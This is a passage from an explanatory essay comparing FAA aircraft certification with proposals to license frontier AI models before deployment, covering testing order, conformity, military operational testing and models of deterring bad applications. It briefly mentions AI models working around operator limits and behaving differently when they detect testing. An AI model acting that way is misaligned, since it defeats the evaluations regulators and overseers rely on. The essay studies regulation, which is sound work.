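# Aircraft certification and AI regulation: should the regulator test only after the developer has finished?

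## What would it mean to regulate AI models the way aircraft are certified?

In aircraft certification, a public authority approves an aircraft's design before airlines and private owners may fly it in ordinary service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the Aviation Safety Agency in the European Union, and most other countries have a similar body. The company that asks for approval, usually the manufacturer, is the *applicant*. If the authority accepts the design, it issues a *type certificate*, which covers every aircraft the company builds to that design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, because a factory can make mistakes when building a good design.

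The applicant must *show* compliance with the rules through calculations and ground and flight tests, and the authority then *finds* whether the design complies. The two sides agree early in the project on the *certification basis*, the rules that apply to that particular design, so that the applicant knows what it will have to prove before it has spent most of its money. No authority has enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the applicant's own staff make findings on its behalf, a practice called *delegation*.

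The American system of aircraft certification grew out of the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed in 1926 after a run of fatal accidents. There were still 51 fatal accidents in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 a year by today's standards, according to Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards*. People who worry about AI look to aviation because of its safety record since then. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to bring the FAA's method to AI, counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, at more than ten million flights a year. The record is very good, though that count makes it look somewhat better than it is. The count leaves out the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an American design with an American certificate, because they happened abroad. It also predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed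 67 people.

Proposals to regulate AI models like aircraft differ in what they would borrow from aviation. The medical AI researchers Ouyang interviewed want the practices aviation uses after approval: thorough training for users, limited immunity for people who report their own honest mistakes, and an independent body to investigate failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) looks to aviation for verifiable risk thresholds, which it says AI rules lack. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that aviation's requirements can carry over to the documents that govern an AI system's behaviour but not to the system itself. *Certified Safe* proposes adopting the central feature of certification, a legal bar on deploying a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments.

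### The claim about timing

One argument concerns only when the authority should begin testing. Manufacturers develop civil aircraft with private money, and the authority has no stake in an aircraft's commercial success. It checks whether the aircraft is safe and whether the pilot's manual gives its performance correctly, and it leaves the market to decide whether airlines want it. The authority therefore has no reason to take part in the trial and error of development, and it normally joins the flight testing only after the manufacturer has found and fixed the faults. If an AI developer is in the same position as the manufacturer, it seems to follow that a government should test a model only after the developer has finished working on it.

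The short version of this argument in the online encyclopedia article on flight testing, which most searchers will find first, has no citation, but textbooks support much of it. Kimberlin's *Flight Testing of Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2003) describes flight testing as the last part of the design process. The tests serve partly to refine the design, so engineers keep changing the aircraft while their colleagues fly it. Gregory and Liu's *Introduction to Flight Testing* (2021) describes a civil authority that grants a certificate to an applicant who submits reports of airworthiness, whereas military test pilots often help plan the tests very early in the design.

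The most direct evidence that companies test before the regulator does comes from three practitioners, Fehrm, Tam and Telesca (2021), in *Bjorn's Corner*, a column on airliner development. They write that a company typically flies and passes every test itself before it applies to repeat them with the regulator aboard, and that a regulator will often turn away an aircraft that is not ready. Their reasons differ from the popular explanation. Immature aircraft waste the regulator's time, because its staff may have to repeat the tests, and the company's own flights establish that the aircraft is safe enough for the regulator's crew to board. Both reasons would apply equally to an airliner paid for by a government, so the popular explanation is at best incomplete, even though it describes the order of testing correctly.

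### How a developer makes and releases a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most current ones are language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software.

The developer first decides how large the model will be, which data to use and how much computing power it will need. In training, the developer runs a vast quantity of text through a network of simple mathematical units, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's *weights*, many billions of numbers, until it predicts each next piece of text well. This takes thousands of specialised chips and often months. *Certified Safe* put the cost for the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million, and projected that a single model would cost a billion dollars to train by 2027 if the trend held. The model's abilities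 emerge from training, sometimes abruptly, rather than being written in by the developer. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or only appear so because of how tests are scored, but either way they will surprise a regulator who tests only now and then, with imperfect tests.

After this first training, a network continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own attempts, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. In this second round, the model learns to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. Both rounds change the same weights, and the second can greatly change what the model does without changing its size or general design.

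During development, and more intensively towards the end, the developer runs *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Some measure useful skills. Others test for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network, or whether it works around the limits its operators set. Developers can run evaluations on copies saved partway through training as well as on the final version.

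A developer's staff can start using a model as soon as it is good enough for tasks such as writing software or running experiments for the next model, which may be well before its public release. The developer may then release it by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model and the developer cannot recall it.

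In either case, customers use a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its standing instructions, tools, memory, safeguards and the software that serves it. The developer can change any of these after release, and often does. *Change control* is the set of rules for which changes to an approved product require new evidence or a new approval. Aviation has detailed rules of this kind.

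An aircraft goes through similar stages. *Civil Aircraft Flight Test and Airworthiness Management Mode Research* (Ding, 2023) lists its flights in order: the applicant's development flights, flights to demonstrate compliance once the configuration is frozen, the authority's own flights, and trials of the aircraft in its intended operation. The table compares these stages with those of an AI model.

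| Aircraft | Frontier model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Design: engineers settle the shape, structure and systems | Planning: the developer chooses data, network and computing power | Engineers can calculate much of an aircraft's behaviour in advance; developers forecast particular abilities poorly |
| Development flights: company pilots look for faults and engineers correct them | Training, further training for behaviour, and evaluations along the way | The model may already do real work inside the company |
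| Certification: the applicant shows compliance and the authority makes its findings | Evaluations of the version meant for release | AI has far fewer settled requirements to test against |
| Service: airlines fly many copies of the design | Release to customers or publication of the weights | Copies of the weights are exact, but the system around them varies |
| Modification: the manufacturer alters the approved design | New weights, instructions, tools or safeguards | Software changes far more often |

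The AI regulator would have an easier job than the FAA in one respect. The FAA certifies production separately from design, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which treats aircraft certification as one pattern for licensing AI, quotes the FAA's definition of production certification as approval to make duplicates of an approved design. Copying a model's weights needs no factory and doesn't introduce manufacturing defects. However, a developer's internal use of a model before certification has no good counterpart in aviation. The equivalent would be a manufacturer that hauled its own freight in an uncertified prototype and used the prototype to help design its successor.

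*Certified Safe* argues that model development is standard enough to map well onto an approval scheme. This is more plausible for a model released after one large training run than for one that its developer constantly retrains and adjusts. Aviation engineers already face this problem when certifying neural networks. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the iterative development of machine learning repeatedly conflicts with aviation standards that require documents at fixed stages.

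### Three questions about timing

The certification authority does its own testing at the end, but it sets its requirements and sees the developer's evidence earlier.

Aviation authorities have general rules in place before a manufacturer starts designing an aircraft, and they set the certification basis, the requirements that apply to that particular design, soon after the manufacturer applies. An AI developer regulated the same way would know, before spending a billion dollars on computing, which requirements its model had to meet.

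The regulator's staff also see evidence long before they fly the aircraft themselves. According to Fehrm and colleagues, they have followed the company's flight tests and know the state of the aircraft well by the time the formal application arrives.

Only the regulator's own tests come late. In the United States, *official testing*, meaning tests by or for the authority to decide on approval, begins only after a Type Inspection Authorization (TIA) or, in some cases, a letter that serves instead. As an exception, the FAA's order *FAA Flight Test Responsibilities, Procedures, and Training* (2005) allowed its crews to fly "occasionally" during development, to get to know a proposal or spot certification problems early. The FAA has since retired the order and moved its relevant contents to an operations manual, according to a memorandum by Smith (2013), *Cancellation of FAA Order 8110.41A*.

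A government would closely follow the aviation sequence if it set requirements before training, read the developer's evaluation results as they came in, and ran its own tests on the finished model. No aviation authority first learns of an aircraft when the manufacturer announces it, so the FAA's example would not support a government that first learned of an AI model that way.

*Certified Safe* proposes that developers obtain a Training Authorization before training a model above some large threshold of computing power. The authorization would record the model's details, a timetable and the developer's estimates of how capabilities will progress, and the regulator would verify agreed safety and security measures. The developer and regulator would write the certification basis during training, which the regulator would oversee. This is somewhat later than in aviation, presumably because it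 is hard to decide what must be shown about a model before anyone knows what it can do. Experiments to show compliance would follow training, and approval would bring conditions on deployment and duties that continued afterward. The scheme keeps the late examination but also requires permission before training, and the reason for that requirement is the first of two places where the comparison with aircraft may fail.

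### Where the comparison may break

Test flying is dangerous, but within limits. A prototype that crashes may kill its crew and perhaps people on the ground, but the company chooses the crew and the airspace, and the crash involves only one copy of the aircraft. A trained model is in effect a single file. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief who copies it is in the same position as if they had trained it, without the expense, and the theft can happen before the developer has released anything. The report also raises the concern that companies may deploy a model internally without approval. If a model can do serious harm from inside the laboratory, a regulator that waits for the finished product may act too late.

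A regulator can require approval during development as well as at the end. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, oversees drug trials from their design onwards because the trials themselves expose patients to the drug. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* takes the FAA as its model for certification and the FDA as its model for controlling development. Which approach suits AI better depends largely on how much harm an unfinished model can do, and to whom.

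The comparison with aircraft may also fail because test results may be less repeatable for AI models. An aviation authority can arrive late and fly a limited programme because an aircraft at a given weight, speed and altitude behaves much as it did when the company flew it a month earlier. Kimberlin warns that earlier results may no longer hold if the design has since changed, so applicants freeze the configuration before the tests that count towards certification. A developer can also freeze a model's weights, but the same weights can give different answers to the same question, and a model may act differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

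The FAA's roadmap for AI in aviation, which *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) summarises, separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in service and is much harder to certify. A frontier model with frozen weights looks like learned AI. But if it has a memory that grows with use and its developer rewrites its instructions every few weeks, the deployed system begins to resemble learning AI, even though the weights haven't changed.

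## How do the manufacturer and the authority divide the testing of a new aircraft?

The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), Order 8110.4C, describes the American procedure for approving a new design and is written mainly for the agency's own staff. The FAA first issued this version in 2005 and lists it as still active. The seventh and latest set of changes, dated October 2023, mostly updates the names of offices.

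The procedure has five phases: conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation and post-certification. The FAA presents them as a simplified model, since engineers revise the design as they go and different parts of an aircraft reach the same phase at different times. Official flight tests come late in the implementation phase.

### Before the tests

In the conceptual design phase, the manufacturer approaches its local FAA office before formally applying. It describes the aircraft, its intended use, its main suppliers and anything new or unusual in the design, and FAA staff explain what certification will involve. The manufacturer gets full access to those staff only once it applies.

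The manufacturer must also submit a *certification plan* with its application. The plan proposes which rules apply, explains how the company will show compliance (by calculation, ground test, flight test or similarity to an approved design), and lists the parts and aircraft the company will test. Much of this is still unknown for a complicated aircraft, so the FAA accepts an incomplete plan and expects the company to finish it before implementation begins. If the plan suggests that the company has not understood the size of the task, the FAA should reject the application.

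The application opens the requirements definition phase. The aircraft must normally meet the airworthiness standards in force on the date of the application, even if the FAA tightens them during the design. An application for an airliner lasts five years, so a manufacturer can't hold on to old rules indefinitely. The FAA appoints a project manager and a team of engineers, test pilots, manufacturing inspectors and specialists in airline operations. It then establishes the certification basis, and the applicant agrees to it. After that, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project unless it must address a danger that it has already made other manufacturers correct. FAA staff are not allowed to promise the applicant a certification date.

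When a design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing standards do not adequately address, the FAA writes *special conditions*, which are extra rules for that project, and normally publishes them for comment. The conditions must provide the same level of safety as the existing standards, and FAA staff may not use them to raise the standard for ordinary features. In the 1980s, for example, the FAA needed special conditions when manufacturers of small aeroplanes began to build main structures from composite materials. In 1993 it added suitable standards to the general rules, so later designs could follow those.

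The FAA can add or amend special conditions as it learns more from design and testing, so the certification basis can change during the project. If a design cannot comply with the exact wording of a rule, the FAA may accept other features that make up for the shortfall, which it calls an *equivalent level of safety*. It may also grant an exemption, which must go through a public process and benefit the public as a whole.

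During compliance planning, the FAA and the manufacturer settle who will examine what. FAA staff keep the decisions most critical to safety, as well as special conditions and other rule-making, and delegate much of the rest. The FAA tells the manufacturer which findings it has kept, but not which of the delegated findings it intends to check. The phase ends when the FAA is satisfied that the plan, if carried out successfully, would show compliance. FAA staff should not approve individual test plans or witness tests before then.

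Congress added to these early duties in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Under the new law, the FAA must require applicants for airliner certificates to disclose safety-critical information. This includes any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, any failure the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling fault that the aircraft needs software to correct in order to meet the rules. The FAA must also check at several set points during the project whether a system has changed enough to count as novel.

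The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed a permanent rule. The agency was still working on it in March 2026, when it extended its interim guidance in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. Under that guidance, which has no legal force of its own, applicants need not report speculative changes but should inform the FAA once a change is more likely than not. Because of such changes, an authority that approves a plan early may be approving it for a different aircraft from the one the manufacturer eventually presents.

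### Making sure the test aircraft matches the design

In the implementation phase, the applicant shows compliance and the FAA makes a finding of compliance. The FAA treats both as separate from collecting data. For example, if a company wants to reuse a part from one certified helicopter in another, the part's old test data remain valid, but the company must show that they are enough for the new use. The FAA keeps no list of approved computer programs, and a well-established method does not guarantee a valid result, so the applicant must also show that calculated data are sound.

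Under section 21.33 of the aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inspection and tests*, an applicant must show that the materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the design before presenting an aircraft or part to the FAA for testing. The applicant also may not change the aircraft or part between that showing and the FAA's test. The FAA can authorise exceptions to both requirements.

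Engineers call this match *conformity*. The applicant inspects the whole article and signs a statement that it conforms, and FAA inspectors then check the features they consider critical. The FAA explains in the order that nobody can determine whether flight data are valid if they come from an aircraft that does not represent the design. For example, a company could honestly report good results from a prototype whose wing was stiffer than the production wing.

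A prototype almost always departs from its drawings in some ways, so inspectors record the departures and FAA engineers decide whether they affect safety or the validity of the test. Once an inspector has cleared a part, the applicant must report any further change to it. After the final ground inspection, the applicant's mechanics may not work on the aircraft without the inspector's agreement. During the flight programme, inspectors and test pilots keep the project manager informed of daily changes.

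On the ground, the FAA may witness an *engineering test* that the company has never run before, such as dropping the landing gear, testing a structure for fatigue or checking whether a material burns. The company first writes a step-by-step plan with pass and fail criteria, which the FAA approves. A witness acting for the FAA then checks that the company follows the plan, and signs a record of the result. The FAA may therefore learn the result at the same time as the company, contrary to the popular account in which it waits until the company has finished.

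### The order of the flights

Flight tests follow a stricter order. Their conditions are in section 21.35 of the aviation rules, which ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, reprints in its training material. Together with the FAA's order, they produce this sequence:

1. The company flies the aircraft to develop it, under an experimental certificate. The results of this research flying are not part of certification.
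2. The company flies tests to show compliance, keeping a record of the aircraft's configuration and conformity on each flight.
3. The company sends the FAA a report of its results, with the calculations behind them. For an airliner, its test pilot must sign the report.
4. The FAA reviews the report and chooses which tests to repeat.
5. The FAA issues the TIA, which authorises the official inspections and tests.
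6. FAA inspectors check the aircraft, and FAA pilots take part in the official flights.
7. The applicant flies the aircraft for a set number of hours to see whether it and its equipment work reliably.
8. The FAA approves the flight manual, holds a final meeting with the applicant and issues the type certificate.

Before the official flights, the applicant must also show compliance with the structural rules, complete the necessary ground inspections and tests, and show that the aircraft conforms to its design. The FAA can then issue the TIA before it has finished reviewing all the data, as long as it expects the aircraft to meet the rules. It may also issue the TIA in stages, so that riskier tests wait until the agency has established basic airworthiness.

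The FAA does not need to repeat all of the company's tests. It selects tests that will help it judge the company's whole package of data, so the official programme serves as a check on the company's own. For the official flights, the company provides the aircraft and gives the FAA's pilots enough flying time to qualify on it. The company's pilot remains in command unless the aircraft has only one seat.

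The flying in step 7 is called *function and reliability testing*. It must last at least 150 hours, or at least 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type that no certified aircraft has used before. Gliders and some small, slow aeroplanes are exempt. The inspector watches how the cabin equipment works and how the company maintains and refuels the aircraft at each stop, so this flying resembles ordinary service more than the earlier tests do. ARSA describes the standard in its training answers as "reasonable assurance" rather than technical certainty. An airliner can fly 150 hours in two or three weeks of normal service, so the tests may reveal common faults but are unlikely to reveal rare ones.

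The applicant must stop the required flight tests if its own pilot is unable or unwilling to fly one of them, or if the applicant or the FAA finds a failure to comply that could make further data meaningless or further flying unduly hazardous. It cannot resume until it has shown that it has corrected the problem. Testing can continue despite less serious failures, but the applicant must resolve all of them before the FAA will issue the certificate.

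In *concurrent testing*, the FAA's crew takes part while the company performs a test for the record, instead of flying the test afterward. The FAA allows this for some low-risk tests, such as those of newly installed electronics, and for tests that are impractical to repeat. One test that is impractical to repeat measures braking at the greatest energy the brakes must absorb. Others establish the lowest speed at which the aircraft can leave the ground, or at which the pilot can keep control after an engine fails. The company must already have flown the aircraft and reported that it is airworthy, and the FAA must complete a risk review. According to the order, the rules put the company's flights first mainly to protect FAA crews from undue hazards, and the risk review now addresses that concern.

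Flights the company made before the FAA inspected the aircraft can also count as evidence. The applicant has to show that the aircraft was essentially identical to the one that later passed inspection, and that the company made no significant changes in between.

A manufacturer can obtain a *provisional type certificate* before the FAA has completed its findings. The certificate permits limited uses of the aircraft, such as training crews, demonstrating it to buyers and testing it in service. The aircraft must already be far advanced to qualify. The applicant must certify that it built the aircraft to the applicable standards and report that it has flown all the manoeuvres needed to show compliance. The prototype normally needs at least 50 hours of flying for one class of provisional certificate and 100 for the other.

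### How a stall speed gets from the rules to the flight manual

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The *stall speed* is roughly the lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up. Section 25.103 of the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* for large aeroplanes sets out how an applicant must determine this speed.

A wing's lift is

L = ½ρV²SC,

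where ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, S is the area of the wing and C is the *lift coefficient*. The coefficient rises as the nose comes up, until it reaches a maximum, C_max. In steady level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight, W, so the lowest possible speed is

V = √(2W / ρSC_max).

Stall speed varies with the square root of the aircraft's weight, so the company can measure stalls at a few weights and calculate the speeds for others. An aircraft that is 10 percent heavier stalls at a speed about 5 percent higher.

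In the test, the pilot sets the engines to idle and slows the aircraft by no more than one knot (one nautical mile per hour) each second until it stalls. The centre of gravity must be where it gives the highest stall speed, which is the least favourable case. When the lift coefficient peaks, the wing's lift may be slightly more or less than the aircraft's weight. Engineers correct for this by dividing the speed measured at that moment by √n, where n is the ratio of lift to weight. If they measure 108 knots when n is 0.96, the corrected stall speed is 108/√0.96, or about 110 knots.

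The definition of stall speed took decades to settle into its present form. Before 2002, applicants used the lowest speed reached during the manoeuvre. By that point the aircraft might already be dropping, with the wing supporting less than the aircraft's full weight, so the recorded speed could be too low. The FAA replaced this measure with the corrected speed, known as the *1-g stall speed*. It also reduced the safety factors that multiply the stall speed, so pilots still flew at about the same speeds.

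An applicant starts by listing this rule in its certification plan and stating that it will show compliance by flight testing. It can use the methods in the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), which explains how to test performance and handling against the rules. The company's pilots fly stalls with the flaps and landing gear in different positions, and its engineers use the measurements to calculate a set of speeds for each arrangement. After the FAA has reviewed the company's report and issued the TIA, FAA pilots can repeat selected stalls. If their results agree with the company's, the FAA has good reason to accept the calculated speeds for weights that its pilots never flew.

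The company then uses those speeds to derive others. The final approach speed must be at least 1.23 times the stall speed with the aircraft set up for landing, or about 136 knots for the aircraft in the example. The company flies the approach at its chosen speed and measures the distance the aircraft needs to descend from 50 feet above the runway, land and stop. It records the result in the performance section of the flight manual. The FAA's flight test engineer must recommend that section for approval, and operations specialists must accept the whole manual, before the agency approves it. American airlines then add a margin under the operating rules. When planning a flight, they normally have to show that a jet could stop within 60 percent of the length of the destination runway.

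An error at the start would affect all these figures. If the company changed the wing's leading edge after the stall tests, it would have to show that the speeds and distances were still correct, or measure them again. The company must therefore control changes most tightly when it would otherwise be making its last improvements.

The ordinary stall rules were not written for some modern aircraft designs. The Airbus A350 has computers that keep the pilot from raising the nose too far, and its engines automatically increase thrust if the aircraft gets slow and its nose is too high. The FAA wrote special conditions that adapt the usual stall requirements to these protections, so Airbus knew before the official flights what it had to show.

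### After the certificate

The post-certification phase begins with a report on the official inspections and tests, which the FAA must complete within 90 days of issuing the certificate. The report lists in chronological order every change made to the prototype during the test programme, and separates the company's own changes from those that the FAA required after finding a failure to comply. For large new airliners and designs with unusual features, the FAA also writes a summary of the main problems and how it and the company resolved them, which teams on later projects can learn from.

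The certificate does not expire, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it. The company remains responsible for the safety of the design for as long as the aircraft are in service. The records of the design and the evidence for it are permanent. The FAA may let the company store some of them, but must still be able to examine them. If experience raises doubts about an approved design, the FAA can open a *special certification review*, bring in outside experts and re-examine both the evidence and the rules. Changes to the design may need further approval.

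### How European practice differs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows a broadly similar order to the FAA. Its applicants must also check that a test article conforms to the design before testing it, and its function and reliability programmes have the same minimums of 150 and 300 hours. The two agencies have worked to align their detailed methods. The FAA has revised its flight test guide to reduce the differences from EASA's, and it intended its stall conditions for the A350 to parallel the European ones.

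EASA puts more weight on approving the company as an organisation. The developer of an airliner normally needs a *design organisation approval*, for which EASA examines how the company manages its engineering and how it independently checks its own demonstrations of compliance. EASA then decides how closely to examine each part of a project, based on how likely the company is to have missed a failure to comply and how badly such a failure could affect safety. Novel or complex features get more scrutiny, and a good record can reduce it. Where EASA chooses not to get involved, it can accept the company's declaration of compliance without checking the evidence itself.

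## Why does an authority with no commercial stake test last?

The popular explanation for why the official test comes late is that the authority has no financial stake in the aircraft. This can be checked against military aviation, where the government pays for the aircraft and will fly it.

### The military comparison

A government that orders a fighter writes the performance it wants into a contract and usually pays for the development. If the aircraft cannot do its job, the armed forces are stuck with it. Military pilots and engineers therefore often join the manufacturer's test team early, sometimes before the first flight. During this *developmental testing*, the joint team looks for faults and checks whether the aircraft meets the contract while the design is still changing.

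*Operational testing* comes later. Congress defined it in section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. For example, a radar might reach its contractual range when the maker's engineers operate it in a clear desert but still be of little use to a tired crew in the rain.

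Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. It did so after scandals over weapons testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from Senator Warren and another Democratic lawmaker (2026). The director, a civilian appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, can take concerns straight to the Secretary of Defense, see all the department's test records and send observers to any operational test. The law makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons, and it forbids the department to give the director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advising the people who run it.

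Under section 4171 of the same title, a major weapon may not go beyond its first small production batches until the operational test is complete and the director has reported to the Secretary and to Congress. The director approves the test plan beforehand and decides how many weapons the test needs. The contractor's employees may not take part unless they would also operate or maintain the weapon in combat, and a firm that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. Simulation alone does not count as a test. The law requires only a report from the director, although CBS News has described the role as a signoff without which no weapon can enter full production. The Secretary may go ahead with a weapon that the director has judged ineffective.

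The Pentagon has as large a stake in its aircraft as any customer could, and it still holds a separate test late. A late official test therefore doesn't depend on the tester having no stake. The Pentagon's stake does seem to explain why its pilots get involved early, since the government pays for every mistake in development. The separate late test has more to do with independence. The officials who ordered a weapon have budgets and careers that depend on it, so Congress gave the final test to a separate office. The FAA needs no such office for airliners because it is already separate from the company that built the aircraft. Military and civil aircraft differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove what caused either arrangement, but it does count against the popular explanation that an authority tests last because it has no commercial stake.

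Part of the delay is also practical, since typical users cannot try a weapon until someone has built one close to the production version. But faults are harder to correct once a factory is running. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect leading practices, one of which Senator Warren's office quoted as "involve testers early". Early involvement is compatible with independence, because the director may advise on developmental tests as early as he or she likes, as long as someone else is responsible for them.

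### What the authority gains by waiting

A civil manufacturer keeps the profits of a successful aircraft and pays for the failures. It abandons some designs before the authority has spent much time on them and corrects others at its own expense. Under the FAA's order on type certification, when a project moves ahead before the rules are settled, the applicant risks delay, redesign and repeated tests, while the agency risks not having staff free at the critical time. If FAA pilots joined the search for faults, the public would pay for part of the manufacturer's development, and the manufacturer would have less reason to find the faults itself.

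An authority that helps with a design may end up judging its own advice. Suppose an FAA engineer suggests a change to the tail to fix a handling problem, and the company spends a year making it. The engineer will find it awkward to report that the new tail does not comply. To avoid the same conflict among consultants, the Pentagon's testing director may not hire advisers who worked on the weapon under test without certifying in writing that they can be impartial, and the department's inspector general must review each waiver. Early contact is safer when the authority explains what the rules require and leaves the company to decide how to meet them.

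One reason the FAA waits is that it has too few staff. Heavy workloads limit its involvement to "a small fraction of the whole", according to the FAA's order, so staff must choose where their attention will do the most good. If they find deficiencies in one place, they can review delegated work they had planned to accept without checking.

A regulator can learn a good deal about an application by checking a small part of it. Suppose an application rests on 1,000 findings, of which 20 are wrong, and the FAA picks 50 at random. It has about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one error. It would still miss most of the errors, but catching one would give it reason not to take the other 950 findings on trust. In practice the FAA does better, because it does not choose at random. Either way, the sample has to come from finished work, or the FAA will use scarce time checking a design that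 later changes.

### When it pays to submit a bad product

Waiting for the applicant works well only if companies have good reason not to submit bad products. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this problem for a regulator that cannot see the quality of a product and a company that can. The company pays C to run a test. If the product passes, approval is worth R. A bad product passes by luck with probability a, so a company that submits one expects to gain

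aR − C.

Applying pays whenever aR is greater than C, or equivalently whenever a is greater than C/R.

In one example, a drug trial costs $10 million and wrongly passes an ineffective drug 5 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, even though the test is just as accurate. If companies then submitted 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs had an 80 percent chance of passing, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be ineffective. With a stricter test that passed only 0.5 percent of ineffective drugs, the company would again expect to lose $5 million by applying.

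In the billion-dollar case, the break-even point is the cost of the test divided by the value of approval (C/R), or 1 percent. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator that doesn't know how many bad products might be submitted gets the best worst-case protection by making them unprofitable to submit. Under the same rule, if approval is worth only five times the cost of the test, the regulator could accept a 20 percent error rate without attracting bluffers, and a 5 percent limit would needlessly turn away some good drugs.

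They also applied the model to simplified versions of the FDA's standards for drugs, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. The table gives the expected profit from submitting a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
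| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The model is a simplification, because real companies care about their reputations and the FDA uses judgement as well as thresholds. An aircraft or drug manufacturer also expects to pay for some of the harm that a bad product does, which makes approval of that product worth less than R. This deterrent is weaker if the harm falls on strangers who can't trace it to the company, or if the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The deterrent in the model also works only on applicants who know their product is bad. A developer who wrongly believes its AI model is safe will still apply, so the authority has to consider the size of the possible harm as well as the applicant's profit.

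### When the test is cheap

An aircraft manufacturer would lose a great deal by failing its official tests, because it might have to redesign and rebuild part of the aircraft. An AI developer can often run an automated evaluation for very little. Suppose an evaluation costs $10,000, including staff time, and releasing the model is worth $1 billion. The developer would then break even on submitting a model that should fail if the evaluation wrongly passed one such model in 100,000. The developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but this doesn't affect whether to submit the model, because that money is already spent.

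If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of dangerous models, a single application has an expected gain of almost $50 million. A developer that fails can also adjust the model a little and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 64 percent after 20 attempts and 95 percent after 60. On average it would take 20 attempts, at a total cost of $200,000. Attempts with similar models are not really independent, so luck alone would probably take longer than this. On the other hand, a developer learns from each failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

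An authority could make failure more expensive by imposing a compulsory wait after a failed test. If the model would earn its billion dollars evenly over a year before becoming obsolete, each day of delay would cost $2.7 million. A three-week wait would cost about $57 million, enough to make the gamble unprofitable at a 5 percent error rate. The wait would also hurt developers whose good models failed by bad luck, but if a good model passes 80 percent of the time, its developer's expected loss from a first failure is only about $11 million.

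The alternative is to make the test stricter as the evidence accumulates. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the model to applicants who can keep testing and stop whenever they like. It uses a running score of the evidence, called an *e-process*, which can start at 1. The score is defined so that a bad product's average is at most 1, however the applicant chooses when to stop. A bad product therefore has at most a 1 in s chance of ever reaching a score of s, so the authority can deter bluffers by withholding approval until the score reaches R/C.

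Suppose a safe model handles 99 percent of test tasks acceptably and an unsafe one handles at most 90 percent. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1, so one failure cancels about 24 successes. If a test costs $10 million and an approval is worth $1 billion, the required score is 100, which takes 49 successes in a row. If the test costs $10,000, the required score rises to 100,000, but that takes only 121 successes in a row. Cheap tests therefore make a very strict standard affordable, though they are dangerous under a lenient one.

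The authority can also release rewards in stages. Chugg and colleagues show that bluffing stays unprofitable if the values of the rewards, each divided by the score needed to earn it, add up to no more than the entry cost, C. If C is $10 million, an authority might allow a limited release worth $200 million at a score of 40, and a full release worth another $800 million at a score of 160. Each stage adds $5 million to the sum, bringing it to the $10 million limit.

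These guarantees apply when one unchanged product is given fresh tests. If the developer retrains the model during testing, the earlier successes are evidence about a different model, so the score has to start again.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that gathers evidence bit by bit, at its own expense, to persuade an evaluator. Because the evaluator does not pay for the research, it is tempted to keep asking for more. A company that expects this will give up sooner, even on some products that would have proved good. The evaluator may therefore do better by committing in advance to a lower standard than it would otherwise choose. Henry and Ottaviani find that society gains from giving the company authority over the process when evidence is expensive enough to collect.

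Aviation authorities make roughly this kind of commitment when they fix the certification basis early. For AI, the argument for leaving control to the developer is strongest for slow, expensive studies, such as trials of whether a model helps people with laboratory work, and weaker for automated tests that either side could run overnight.

### Tuning the product to the test

A test with a fixed error rate can also lose its value with repeated use. Developers of machine learning systems usually keep some data out of training and test the finished system on it, because a system may do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. If they keep adjusting the system in response to its score on this *held-out* data and retesting it on the same data, they gradually fit the system to that sample.

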